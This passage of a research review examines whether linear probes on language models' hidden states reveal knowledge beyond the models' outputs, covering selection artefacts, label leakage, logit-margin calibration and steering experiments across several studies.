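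Liang and colleagues traced the false gains to how the software chose which version of each probe to keep. It kept the one with the best validation accuracy, while the comparison used log loss. Accuracy depends only on whether each probability is above or below one half, so it can stop improving long before the probabilities are good. The probe with confidence alone was affected most. On average, the software kept its version from epoch 18 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), while selecting by log loss would have kept the one from epoch 56. For the probe that also had routing, the averages were 37 and 42. Routing looked useful mainly because the confidence-only baseline was undertrained. When the researchers selected versions from the same training runs by log loss, false gains fell from 50 of 120 tests to none. In a second implementation, they replaced the routing signals with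 random noise and got 80 false gains in 120 tests when selecting by accuracy and none when selecting by log loss.

A common control, which compares real routing with routing shuffled between images, still produced 308 false gains in 1,920 tests under the old rule.

The corrected comparison had a different flaw: it missed real effects. When the researchers planted a weak signal of about 0.005 nats in the routing features, it found the signal in none of 20 trials in each of two settings. A *conditional permutation test* found it in 11 and 10. This test reassigns the routing signals among images 79 times, favouring assignments that are plausible given each image's output, and retrains the probe each time. The p-value is

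p = (1 + number of reassignments with at least the observed gain) / 80

Every reassignment goes through the same training, so quirks of training affect the real and reassigned data alike. But the test has to estimate which routing signals are plausible for a given output, and a poor estimate can itself produce false positives.

Linear probes avoided the training problem, but they can still show a false gain. Liang and colleagues give an example in which the output O is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the chance of a correct answer depends on O². A linear probe on O does no better than a constant guess, because −1 and 1 have the same effect. Adding the feature R = O² lowers the probe's log loss by about 0.026 nats, even though R is calculated from O and adds no information. A linear probe on hidden states can likewise beat one on the logits even when the hidden states hold no extra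 information, because the useful pattern is easier to extract from them with a weighted sum.

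## Why is a probe sometimes right when the model answers wrongly?

Knowledge probes are often more accurate than the model's own answers. The model may have computed the right answer and then output a different one. The probe may also have learned something from its training labels that the model was not given, such as that a benchmark rewards cautious answers. Or the probe may simply handle uncertainty better, or respond to visible features of an answer, such as its length, that correlate with correctness. Several of these explanations can be true at once, and published studies vary a good deal in how many they rule out.

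### Confident and uncertain disagreements

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, looked at individual questions on which a probe and an output disagreed. They used two early language models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, and turned three datasets into choices between two answers. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions based on web searches, SciQ has science exam questions, and CREAK has statements that are either true or false. The model's answer was the option to which it gave the higher probability. The probe was a linear classifier on the final hidden state of a question-answer pair, and it learned from labelled pairs in each dataset's training split. The accuracies, in percent, were:

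| Dataset | Model | Output | Probe | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | GPT2-XL | 61.8 | 62.9 | no gain |
| BoolQ | GPT-J | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| SciQ | GPT2-XL | 76.1 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| SciQ | GPT-J | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| CREAK | GPT2-XL | 51.1 | 63.5 | no gain |
| CREAK | GPT-J | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

The probe outperformed the model's outputs in every comparison, by less than a point in one and by more than 20 in another. Its large leads on CREAK call for caution because the outputs there were barely better than chance. Liu and colleagues used one prompt template per experiment and thought better ones probably existed, especially for CREAK.

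They sorted the disagreements by how confident the probe and the output were. In *confabulation*, the output is confidently wrong and the probe has low confidence. In *"deception"*, the output is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. The quotation marks are theirs; they took the word from earlier papers and did not mean that the models intend anything. In *heterogeneity*, the probe does better on some questions and the output does better on others, so the probe can be more accurate overall just because it does better on more of them.

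If models often worked out the right answer and then gave another, "deception", where the probe is right and the output is wrong, should be common. It was rare on BoolQ and SciQ, and the reverse happened nearly as often. Only CREAK had a significant number of "deception" cases, and the probe also made many errors there. Most of the evidence for hidden answers therefore came from the one dataset where the prompt barely worked.

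When a model confabulates, a probe can be more accurate than the model's output even if the probe finds no strong knowledge of the answers. Suppose a model answers 100 hard questions with 95% confidence each time and gets 50 right, while the probe gives its preferred option a probability of 55% each time and gets 55 right. The probe gets five more questions right, but its reading is only weak evidence about any one of them. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that the probes were well calibrated on all three datasets, while GPT-J's outputs were reasonably calibrated only on SciQ.

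They also averaged the two sets of probabilities:

p = λ · p_probe + (1 − λ) · p_output

They chose the weight λ on 500 validation questions. The average beat the probe in four of the six cases, and on SciQ with GPT-J it gained almost two points. That gain would be hard to explain if the probe captured all the information in the model and the output were a degraded copy of it. At least on SciQ, the output contained useful information that the linear probe missed.

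### The probe has had lessons

A probe trains on labelled examples of the task, while the model usually gets only a prompt. To see how much this matters, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question-answer pairs and then asked it the questions directly. The fine-tuned model beat the probe by 6.9% on SciQ and 4.0% on CREAK, but the probe still led by 1.7% on BoolQ. In a talk also called *Cognitive Dissonance*, Casper (2023) concluded that the probe's advantage probably comes from comparing a many-shot method with a zero-shot one, and warned against treating it as a sign of latent knowledge.

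Fine-tuning adjusts the whole network, so unlike a linear probe, it can teach a model things that were not in its hidden states before. The fine-tuned model's better result shows that the labels were valuable, but not how much of the probe's original lead came from them.

Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, trained one linear probe for each of five open models on pairs of Python functions, one with a security flaw and one with the flaw fixed. The pairs covered four types of flaw, including SQL injection. Wiryadi tested the same probes on code close to the training data and on code further from it. On other functions with the same types of flaw, the probes were 72% to 77% accurate, while the models' own YES or NO answers were 49% to 52% accurate, about chance.

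The probes then scored 147 real vulnerabilities of types not in their training data. The win rate is the share of pairs in which the flawed function gets a higher risk score than its fix, and random scoring would give 50%.

| Model | Familiar flaws: probe accuracy | Familiar flaws: prompted accuracy | New flaws: probe win rate | New flaws: best prompted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 76.3% | 52.4% | 61.2% | 57.8% |
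| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 73.7% | 51.8% | 66.2% | 56.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 77.0% | 48.8% | 60.8% | 44.7% |
| Devstral Small | 73.7% | 50.0% | 66.9% | 53.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.7% | 50.0% | 63.4% | 56.2% |

The two halves of the table use different measures, so their numbers can't be compared directly. The probes lead by more than 20 points on familiar flaws, but on new ones they lead the best prompt by only 3 to 16 points. That lead was statistically significant only for DeepSeek-Coder.

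The prompted win rates come from the relative probabilities of YES and NO, in most cases after the model had written out its reasoning. The written verdicts were much less useful, because the models gave both functions the same verdict in 72% to 97% of pairs. So part of the gap between the probe and the written verdicts already exists between the model's probabilities and those verdicts.

These probes may well have learned the task from their labels on the familiar flaws. Wiryadi kept each software project entirely in either the training or the test data, so the probes couldn't rely on memorised code, but they could learn what those four flaws look like. The result on new flaws is better evidence that the hidden states carry a general security signal, though a modest one. Fixes often add code, such as a check on the input, so simple features like length may still explain part of the win rate.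 A baseline using only such features would show how much of it depends on the model.

### Picking from the model's own answers

In a different test, the model writes several answers and the probe chooses one, so the probe can't score well by supplying an answer the model would never give. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes to predict whether a model's answer was correct, reading the hidden state at the words that carry the answer ("Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford"). For Mistral 7B Instruct on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the AUC was 0.85 at those words, compared with 0.71 at the last token of the reply.

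They then sampled 30 answers to each question and took the one with the highest probe score. On TriviaQA, Mistral's accuracy was 63% with greedy decoding, 67% with a majority vote over the samples and 71% with the probe. On arithmetic problems, the figures were 55%, 57% and 70%. But for the version of Mistral without instruction training, the probe did worse than the majority vote on TriviaQA, with 62% accuracy compared to 65%.

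The most striking results come from splitting the questions by how the 30 samples turned out. These are for Mistral 7B Instruct on TriviaQA:

| Pattern in the 30 samples | Greedy | Majority | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly correct | 88% | 99% | 89% |
| Mostly the same wrong answer, correct at least once | 11% | 0% | 53% |
| A right and a wrong answer about equally often | 32% | 50% | 78% |
| More than ten different answers, correct at least once | 23% | 38% | 56% |

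For example, when asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, the model answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon" once. The probe picked Blaenavon, which is correct.

The probe's overall gain of four points over majority voting is a fairer figure than its striking result in the second row. The researchers needed the correct answers to sort the questions into rows, and a majority vote scores zero in the second row by construction. Someone using the probe wouldn't know which row a question belonged to, and in the first row the probe did ten points worse than a vote.

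The probe can't have learned about Blaenavon from labels on other questions, but it could have learned what good answers tend to look like. Two later studies suggest that this possibility should be taken seriously. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe chose among four sampled answers to each question. On 39 questions with both right and wrong answers available, it picked a right one 34 times, compared with 23 expected from random choice. A selector that saw only surface features, such as the answer's length and whether it had a final-answer line, picked a right one 35 times. Most of these sets of four included an answer that a parser couldn't read, and avoiding that answer was often enough to pick a right one. On a second pool of answers, the probe was right 27 times out of 32 and the surface selector 24 times, but there were too few questions to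 tell whether the difference was real.

The labels can also mislead. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* had small models write the conclusions of logical arguments and first judged them by keyword overlap with the right conclusion. Keyword overlap depends partly on an answer's visible form, so anything that tracks form, including a probe, will predict the label. When two stronger language models judged the conclusions instead, the share judged correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5%. For a 4-billion-parameter model, ten surface features then predicted correctness with an AUC of about 0.95, compared with 0.82 for hidden states. Orgad and colleagues also labelled most of their datasets with automatic heuristics, but their answers were mostly short names and numbers, where matching is more reliable, so the problem is probably smaller for them.

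Their own transfer tests support the same conclusion. A probe trained on one of ten datasets and tested on another rarely beat a simple score based on the model's output probabilities. The exceptions were mostly pairs of tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. A probe that had found a general signal for "this answer is true" should have done better.

### Knowledge as a ranking

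Gekhman and colleagues tried to define what it means for a model to know more than it outputs. As in the Volvo example, they paired right answers with wrong ones and measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which a scoring method gave the right answer the higher score. They called this share K.

A stricter measure, K*, is 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 otherwise. The definition counts all correct phrasings, so a model that ranks "NYC" highly but "New York City" below "Boston" doesn't have full knowledge of where the Empire State Building is.

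K depends on the scoring method, so we can compare methods by the K they give. External methods use only the model's output probabilities, while internal methods can use its hidden states. A model has *hidden knowledge* of a set of facts if some internal method gives a higher average K than every external method, by more than a margin that allows for noise.

The study tried three external methods, since nobody can try them all. The first was the probability that the model would generate the answer, and the second was the same probability adjusted for the answer's length. For the third, called P(True), the researchers showed the model a question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and measured the probability of the reply meaning "correct". The internal method was a linear probe.

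The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product and which label represents a musician. They chose these four kinds of question because the answers are hard to guess and easy to mark. A larger language model marked the greedy answer and the 1,000 sampled answers to each question.

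The probe had a higher average K than all three external methods for every model and every relation. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best external method, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. These percentages are relative, so an increase in K from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40%.

P(True) was the best external method throughout, and it did particularly well for Llama, which is why Llama's gap is small. On the Volvo B58 question, it ordered five of the eight pairs correctly, against three for the generation probability, but it gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score of 0.980. Asking a model to check answers therefore reveals some knowledge that looks hidden when it generates them. A better checking prompt might shrink the gap further, which is a weakness of any definition that requires beating all external methods.

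### Answers that never appear

In 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. But the candidates always included the reference answer, and in 9% of all questions the probe ranked it above every wrong answer even though the model had never generated it. In some of those cases, the model may have generated another correct phrasing, as it did with "Volvo". When the researchers required that no correct answer appeared in any phrasing and that the reference answer had a probability below 1%, the figure was 7.2%.

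How surprising this is depends on the number of wrong candidates. With four, as in the Volvo example, a random ranking would put a single right answer first one time in five. But the marking model labeled over 300,000 candidates wrong for the spouse relation alone, so those questions seem to have had far more wrong candidates, and luck can't explain much of the result there.

The practical gain from using the probe was small. Averaged over the three models, greedy decoding answered 21.2% of the questions correctly, a majority vote 22.0%, and the probe's choice among the samples 23.7%. A perfect selector would have reached 44.3%, so the probe found the right answer in only about half of the questions where one was available. Its accuracy rose to 32.0% when the reference answer was added to samples that lacked it, but this requires already knowing the answer.

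Gekhman and colleagues chose their training labels more carefully than most. If researchers label whatever answers a model gives, the correct answers come mainly from easy questions and the wrong ones from hard questions, so a probe may learn only to tell easy questions from hard ones. To avoid this, they trained the probe mostly on questions the model answered correctly under greedy decoding. For each of these questions, they used the greedy answer as the correct example and a wrong answer sampled at high temperature as the incorrect one. They removed training questions that also appeared in the test set, and for questions about marriages they made sure that no person asked about in training was the answer to a test question.

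With these precautions, I don't see how the probe could have learned the facts from its labels. Training a linear classifier on who wrote one book doesn't help it identify the author of another. Increasing the training data from 1,000 to 2,000 questions also made little difference, which suggests that the probe was learning to read the model's internal state rather than memorizing individual facts.

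The probe might still have learned something about the form of the answers. In training, the right answers were greedy outputs and the wrong ones came from high-temperature sampling, which tends to produce odder text. In testing, the added reference answers were tidy names from a database, ranked against samples from the model. A preference for tidy names would help the probe in exactly the cases that make up the 9%. A classifier given only the candidates' text would be a good check on this. A simple preference for likely answers can't be the explanation, because the model was very unlikely to generate the reference answers in those cases.

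### Two readings of one hidden state

Park and colleagues studied multiple-choice questions, where the right answer is always one of the options. For each benchmark, they compared the knowledge probe's answers with the model's. In the table, "gain" is the probe's accuracy minus the model's, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B accuracy | Gain | Agreement | Qwen2.5 7B accuracy | Gain | Agreement |
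|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions) | 56.7% | +19.6 | 62.1% | 58.8% | +21.3 | 61.8% |
| BBQ-Age (age stereotypes) | 59.9% | +29.3 | 59.2% | 83.2% | +9.3 | 84.0% |
| GSM8k (school mathematics) | 32.6% | +4.1 | 53.7% | 47.8% | +2.5 | 60.3% |
| BBH-Algorithmic (logic puzzles) | 45.1% | +5.5 | 62.1% | 51.0% | +4.4 | 69.6% |
| MMLU STEM | 54.7% | +0.2 | 91.1% | 65.2% | +0.2 | 89.7% |
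| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 85.0% | +0.2 | 98.0% | 90.9% | 0.0 | 98.5% |

I find the MMLU STEM row one of the most informative. Llama got 45% of these questions wrong. Given the two accuracies and 91% agreement, the probe must have chosen the same wrong option on at least four fifths of them. The probe was trained on about 10,000 prompts labelled with the correct answer, but it still mostly reproduced the model's mistakes. Labels alone evidently don't let a linear probe answer science questions that the model can't.

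The same calculation gives a very different result on TruthfulQA. The probe was right and the model wrong on between 20% and 29% of the questions, while the reverse was true on at most 9%.

The probe gains 20 points or more on some benchmarks and nothing on others. Park and colleagues suggest that this is because a tendency to give definite answers overrides the knowledge encoded in the models. About half of the BBQ questions have "undetermined" as the right answer, because the text doesn't say which person did something. Llama chose that option in 13% to 27% of cases, while the knowledge probes chose it in 38% to 51%.

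Another possible explanation is that the probe learns a pattern in the benchmark's labels. A probe trained on BBQ can learn that "undetermined" is often right, and one trained on TruthfulQA can learn to avoid answers that sound like folklore. Science exams have no single rule like these that applies to many questions, and the probe's gain disappears on them. The hidden states matter under either explanation, because the probe can only apply a rule if they encode which option is which. But the accuracies don't show whether the hidden states also encode the correct answer or whether the probe picks it using a rule learned from the labels.

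The probe's lead shrinks in larger models. On TruthfulQA, it was 22 points for Qwen3 4B, 14 for Qwen3 14B and 10 for Qwen3 32B.

Park and colleagues also compared the directions the two probes use. A probe's weights for the options define a *subspace*, the small set of directions in the hidden state that affect its choice. The angle between two subspaces is 0° if they coincide and 90° if they are perpendicular. On the benchmarks with large gaps, the average angle between the knowledge and prediction subspaces was 60° to 80° in the middle layers and rose to nearly 90° in the late ones. Random subspaces of the same size are about 88.7° apart, because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. So by the late layers, the two probes' subspaces overlapped about as little as random ones would.

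Perpendicular weights don't make the two readings independent, because the entries of a hidden state are correlated and the probes can still give similar scores. A second measure compares the states after projecting them onto each subspace, with 1 meaning the same pattern across questions. It gave 0.4 to 0.8, while random subspaces scored below about 0.2.

Across eight benchmarks, larger angles went with lower agreement. The rank correlation was 0.976 for Llama and 0.619 for Qwen, though the Qwen correlation was not statistically significant. These correlations may partly reflect how often the model was right. When a model is 90% accurate, its answers match the correct ones on 90% of the training examples, so the two probes learn from nearly the same labels and should end up with similar weights.

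### Pushing the output toward the probe

The researchers then used both probes to change the model's answers. Their method, KAPPA, makes the smallest change to the hidden state that brings the prediction probe's scores into line with the knowledge probe's:

h′ = h + W(WᵀW)⁻¹(α · s_know − s_pred)

W holds the prediction probe's weights, with one column per option. The vectors s_know and s_pred are the two probes' scores for the options, and α sets the strength of the push.

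Suppose a hidden state is (2, −1) and, for one option, the knowledge probe's score is the first entry and the prediction probe's score is the second. Only the knowledge probe favours the option. With α = 1, the smallest change that raises the prediction score to match the knowledge score is to add 3 to the second entry, which gives (2, 2). The knowledge score stays at 2 because the two directions are perpendicular. In the experiments, α was 30 when the researchers changed one layer and 10 when they changed several, so the second entry in this example would become 60 or 20. At these settings, the method greatly amplifies the knowledge probe's preference instead of just matching it.

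Changes at six layers raised Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 56.7% to 73.5%, close to the probe's 76.3%, and on BBQ-Age from 59.9% to 76.8%. Qwen2.5 7B improved less, from 58.8% to 64.1% on TruthfulQA, although its probe had reached 80.1%. The effect was weaker on free-form answers, where Qwen's accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 41.7% to 44.2%.

The gains show that KAPPA affects the model's output, but not where the probe's better answers came from. KAPPA would transfer a rule the probe learned from the labels just as well as knowledge the model already had. It also transfers the probe's mistakes. Qwen3 14B got 63.5% of the GSM8k questions right, while its knowledge probe got only 56.6%. Changing one layer raised agreement between the model and the probe from 63.5% to 73.8% and lowered the model's accuracy to 53.0%.

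On GSM8k, Qwen2.5 7B was 47.8% accurate when it had to choose an option immediately, and its knowledge probe did only slightly better, at 50.3%. When the model could write freely, its accuracy rose to 91.6%. A linear probe could not yet recover most of the answers the model was capable of finding when the model had to choose immediately.

Probes trained on one benchmark mostly failed on others, but there were exceptions. Probes trained on TruthfulQA, for example, raised Llama's agreement on BBQ-Age by 5.7 points. This is some evidence of a shared signal, since the two benchmarks have different questions and option symbols. But probes trained on BBQ-Age itself raised agreement by 15 to 22 points, so much of what they learned was probably specific to that benchmark.

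### Testing what the labels taught

One can separate the model's contribution from that of the labels by training the same probe, with the same labels, on earlier layers. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* did this with Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, on the task of judging whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. The probe's AUC was at most 0.60 through the fourth layer and about 0.95 by the sixteenth, on argument structures absent from the probe's training data. Because the labels were identical, the improvement must come from what the model computed between those layers. Some of that computation may only gather the relevant words at the position the probe reads, which the model has to do before it can reason about them.

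When the researchers removed the premises from the prompt and left only the proposed conclusion, a probe still reached an AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 for the full prompt. Much of the signal therefore came from how plausible the conclusion sounded. The difference depended on how they had made the false conclusions. If they had negated a true one, the conclusion alone gave 0.933. If they had swapped the roles of two things in the sentence, the conclusion alone gave only 0.592 and the full prompt gave 0.915, which is good evidence that the model had related the conclusion to the premises.

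The researchers also built a task in which a statement's wording doesn't reveal whether it is true. An ant moves around a grid, and the model has to judge a statement about where it ends up. Every false position is the true endpoint of some other path. The probe scored 0.704 on paths of two or three steps. On paths of four to six steps it scored only 0.581 after 1,600 labeled examples, so the labels had not taught the probe to add up the moves. A linear probe's successes are easier to trust if it also fails on tasks the model can't do.

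None of these checks shows that the information is particular to one model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this by predicting whether a model would answer a question correctly from another model's hidden states for the same question. The other model's states worked as well as its own for mathematics, and for factual questions in two of the three models. This could be because models tend to fail on the same questions, since pairs of models were both right or both wrong about 80% of the time on facts and 75% on mathematics.

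So the researchers kept the same probes and tested them only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, a model's own states now had an advantage of about 5% for all three models and all three datasets. They still had no advantage on mathematics. These probes predicted whether a model would answer correctly and didn't choose answers, but the result is consistent with the study of never-generated answers. A model's hidden states seem most likely to hold information that neither the question nor another model would provide when the question is about facts.

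## Is the probe's answer already in the model's output scores?

Many comparisons in the last section set a probe against the answer the model chose. That answer is only the option with the highest score, and the other scores may carry information too. For example, a model might score YES above NO on every statement, but by a wider margin on true statements than on false ones. Its answer would always be YES, but the margin would still separate the true statements from the false ones, so a probe that separated them would not have found anything hidden.

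### A wrong choice with the right answer in the scores

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, give a minimal example. The correct class Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model's final hidden state is simply Z. The logits for class 0 and class 1 are

S = (0, Z − 2)

| Correct class Z | Logit of class 0 | Logit of class 1 | Model's choice | Probability of class 1 |
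|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | class 0 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | class 0 | 0.27 |

The model always picks class 0, so it is right half the time. A probe on the hidden state is right every time, including when the model is wrong. The second logit also identifies the correct class every time, since it is −1 for class 1 and −2 for class 0. Adding 1.5 to that logit would make all of the model's choices correct.

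The general point uses conditional entropy, H(Z | X), which measures how much uncertainty about Z remains once X is known. If R is the final hidden state, S the logits of the candidate answers and Ẑ the model's choice, then

H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ)

The model computes S from R and Ẑ from S, and neither step can add information about Z. In the example the three values are 0, 0 and 1 bit, so the whole loss happens when the model picks the highest logit. Comparing a probe with the emitted answer covers both steps, so it can't show which one lost the information. A probe can show that the scores lack information only if it beats a decoder fitted to the scores on the same questions.

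It also matters which scores the decoder gets. A model has many more tokens in its vocabulary than entries in its hidden state, so one could normally recover the final hidden state exactly from the complete list of logits by solving linear equations. It is therefore more useful to test whether a simple decoder can read the right answer from the scores of the answer tokens alone.

### Decoders for states and for logits

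Ravulapalli and Chadha ran such a comparison on Pythia-1.4B, a small open model with public checkpoints from throughout its training. Each prompt listed six invented pairings of a name and a task, with 25 possible tasks, followed by some distracting tokens and a question about one name's task. The researchers fitted one linear decoder to the final hidden state and another to the 25 task logits, then tested both on a prompt template that was not used to train either.

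At the end of training, Pythia got 193 of the 250 test questions wrong. On those questions, the state decoder identified the right task 14.0% of the time and the logit decoder 18.1%. The logit decoder's log loss was lower by 0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.179 to 0.162. Over all 250 questions, the state decoder's loss was lower by 0.096, but that interval also included zero.

This null result is weak. Random guessing among the six tasks in the prompt would be right 16.7% of the time, so both decoders recovered little information on the questions the model got wrong. Each decoder was trained on only about 20 examples per task. In a separate experiment on the same model, a probe at a layer selected for the purpose recovered the right task on 95% of the model's errors. Information may therefore be lost or become harder to read before the final state, and comparing the final state with the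 logits wouldn't reveal this.

On a saved set of 400 questions, the fully trained model made 272 errors, and the probe had the right answer on 225 of them. In 78 of those 225 cases, the model gave the right task a probability of at least one sixth, the share each task would get in an even split over the six. In the other 147 it gave less, but a low probability can still be informative. In the two-class example, class 1 never gets more than 0.27, and the answer can still be read from its probability.

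The objection applies best to a test where six models had to track a variable's value through a Python program. On the models' errors, a probe recovered the right value at 5.8 to 9.3 times the chance rate. This is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it sounds, because the probe did not beat the logits for any of the six models, and the value it recovered was the model's second choice 29% to 41% of the time.

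Ravulapalli and Chadha also tried to repair errors on the name-and-task prompts by adding a vector to the hidden state. The vector was half as long as the hidden state and pointed from the emitted answer towards either the correct answer or the probe's answer. A random vector of the same length served as a control. The table shows how many errors each vector repaired.

| Pythia model and training step | Errors | Correct target | Probe's target | Random direction |
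|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B, step 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| 1.4B, step 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
| 1.4B, step 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |
| 6.9B, step 1,000 | 221 | 29 | 18 | 5 |
| 6.9B, step 8,000 | 214 | 98 | 35 | 7 |
| 6.9B, step 143,000 | 182 | 159 | 100 | 15 |

By the end of training, steering towards the probe's answer repaired 64% of the smaller model's errors, compared with 8% for a random direction. It also did little harm to answers that were already right, since accuracy over all questions rose from 32.3% to 75.3%. But successful steering does not show that the model had the answer. At step 8,000, steering towards the correct answer repaired 80% of the errors because the researchers supplied that answer. The probe's targets came from the model, but a decoder on the logits might have picked many of the same ones. The experiment didn't compare the probe with such a decoder,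 so it doesn't settle whether the probe read anything that the output scores lacked.

### A model that always answers YES

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* describes a case close to the two-class example in a real model. The researchers gave Qwen3-0.6B a list of premises and a proposed conclusion, and asked it to reply YES if the conclusion followed and NO if it didn't. The 600 arguments came from 30 argument structures, each written out for 20 subject areas. Each argument appeared once with its true conclusion and once with a false one that differed by a single edit, such as an added negation or two swapped parts. The model answered YES on all 1,200 trials, so its accuracy was 50%.

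A linear probe on the model's 18th layer separated the valid conclusions from the false ones with an AUC of 0.964 and was right on 89.8% of trials. The researchers always tested it on an argument structure left out of its training data.

They then looked at the *logit margin*, the logit of YES minus the logit of NO. The margin is a weighted sum of the final hidden state, so it is in effect a linear probe fitted by the model's own training. Without any further fitting, it had an AUC of 0.887, so a valid conclusion usually got a higher margin than a false one. But the model outputs NO only if the margin is below zero, and the average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, with none of the 1,200 trials below it.

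If the ranking is good and only the cut-off is wrong, moving the cut-off should repair the answers. The researchers fitted a single cut-off on 29 structures, applied it to the 30th, and repeated this for every structure. The fitted cut-off was about 2.93, so the corrected answer is YES only if the YES logit is at least that far above the NO logit. This raised accuracy from 50% to 81.0%, closing 31 of the 40 points between the model and the probe. The hidden states still had an AUC 0.076 higher than the margin's (95% interval 0.057 to 0.096), but most of what looked like hidden knowledge was already in the two output scores.

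Finding that number takes outside information. The fitted version used labelled examples. Answering YES on the half of the trials with the highest margins also gave 81.0%, without labels, but only because the researchers knew that half of the conclusions were valid. Estimating the bias from prompts with placeholder content gave only 55.9%. A cut-off fitted for one wording of the question carried over only partly to others, with 77% to 83% accuracy where the two wordings had similar offsets and 63% to 75% where the offsets differed by about two standard deviations. So someone who has a single reply and its logits needs to calibrate the margin before reading a verdict from it, although that takes much less data than training a probe.

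Worked examples in the prompt calibrated the margin almost as well as fitting did. With four examples, the average margin moved from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and accuracy rose to 81.9%. The AUC barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893, so the examples seem to have taught the model little about which conclusions follow and mainly stopped it from answering YES to everything. When the model could reason for up to 2,048 tokens first, its accuracy reached 90.2%, more than any cut-off on the original margin could achieve, so the reasoning presumably helped it judge which conclusions follow.

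The version of Qwen3-0.6B from before instruction training also output YES nearly every time, with an average margin 2.6 standard deviations above zero. This suggests that the model's tendency to answer YES did not come from training it to please people.

The researchers found the same pattern in five models when they varied the wording, answer words and option order. In the 90 combinations where the answer words had a natural meaning, accuracy fell as the offset grew (rank correlation −0.93). Beyond an offset of about two standard deviations, accuracy was at chance however well the margin ranked the conclusions. A poor score under one prompt can therefore reflect the prompt more than what the model has worked out.

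### Miscalibration, misalignment and absence

When a model's answers are at chance, the paper distinguishes three possible explanations by comparing the AUC of the margin with that of a probe:

| Explanation | Margin AUC | Probe AUC | What could repair the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | high | high | a different cut-off |
| Misalignment | near 0.5 | high | something that uses the hidden states |
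| Absence | low | about as low | neither |

*Misalignment*, which the paper also calls concealment, is what people usually mean when they say a model knows more than it shows. The information is in the hidden state, but the direction that separates YES from NO in the output doesn't capture it. The logic task showed mostly miscalibration, with a little misalignment. The model's output direction separated valid from false conclusions about 75% as well as the probe's direction did.

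In the maze task, where an ant moves around a grid, Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES on every trial, but here the margin captured less than half of the probe's advantage over chance on paths of two or three steps (AUC 0.587 for the margin and 0.704 for the probe). This is the study's best example of misalignment, although neither signal was strong. On paths of four to six steps, the AUC was 0.538 for the margin and 0.581 for the probe. The paper classifies this as absence, which means only that a linear probe found little. A nonlinear probe might find more, as happened with GPT-OSS-20B at high reasoning effort.

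Some prompts don't fit any of the three explanations. In the remaining 30 combinations, the model had to answer with arbitrary symbols, for example "B" if the conclusion was supported and "A" if it wasn't. With one order of the options, Qwen3-4B had a margin AUC of 0.03, so it almost always ranked false conclusions above valid ones. No cut-off can correct a reversed ranking, and accuracy stayed at about 50% even with a fitted one. The paper attributes this to a failure to connect the symbols with their meanings. But the output scores still contained the verdict, attached to the wrong letters. Reversing the ranking would raise the AUC to 0.97, and a decoder trained on the margin would learn to reverse it from a few labelled examples.

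### The gap in larger models

The researchers repeated the logic task with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3:

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free-form replies | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, forced choice | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with a fitted cut-off | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| Margin AUC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe AUC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

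When the models reply freely, the 8B model scores lower than the 4B one because of how it formats its replies, not because it reasons worse. It gave neither YES nor NO in 113 of its 1,200 replies, and the researchers counted those as wrong. Its accuracy on the other replies was 93.7%. A probe would therefore appear considerably more accurate than the 8B model's free-form answers, but most of the difference would come from replies that ignored the requested format.

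The gap between probe and margin shrank from 0.076 to 0.010 and then 0.008, and at 8B its 95% interval barely excludes zero. The paper concludes that concealment shrinks with scale. That is probably right, but the change in the gap overstates the effect, because the probe can improve on a margin with an AUC of 0.98 by at most 0.02. The probe's advantage as a share of the pairs that the margin ranked wrongly fell less sharply, from about two thirds at 0.6B to about two fifths at 8B.

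The remaining gap has little practical value, as the 4B model's errors show. The model got 82 trials wrong, and the probe was right on 52 of them (63.4%). But the probe's overall accuracy was 95.0%, only about 22 trials better than the model's, so the probe must have been wrong on about 30 trials that the model got right.

### Baselines that see no hidden states

The logic task allows only two answers, so the visible reply contains no information beyond the choice itself, while a written-out answer contains much more. When the same researchers had models write their own conclusions, ten features of the text, such as its length and whether it looked complete, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. Adding the hidden states to these features did not improve the predictions. These small models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot. Even before the answer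 began, four features of the problem, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, predicted correctness better than every probe on new data.

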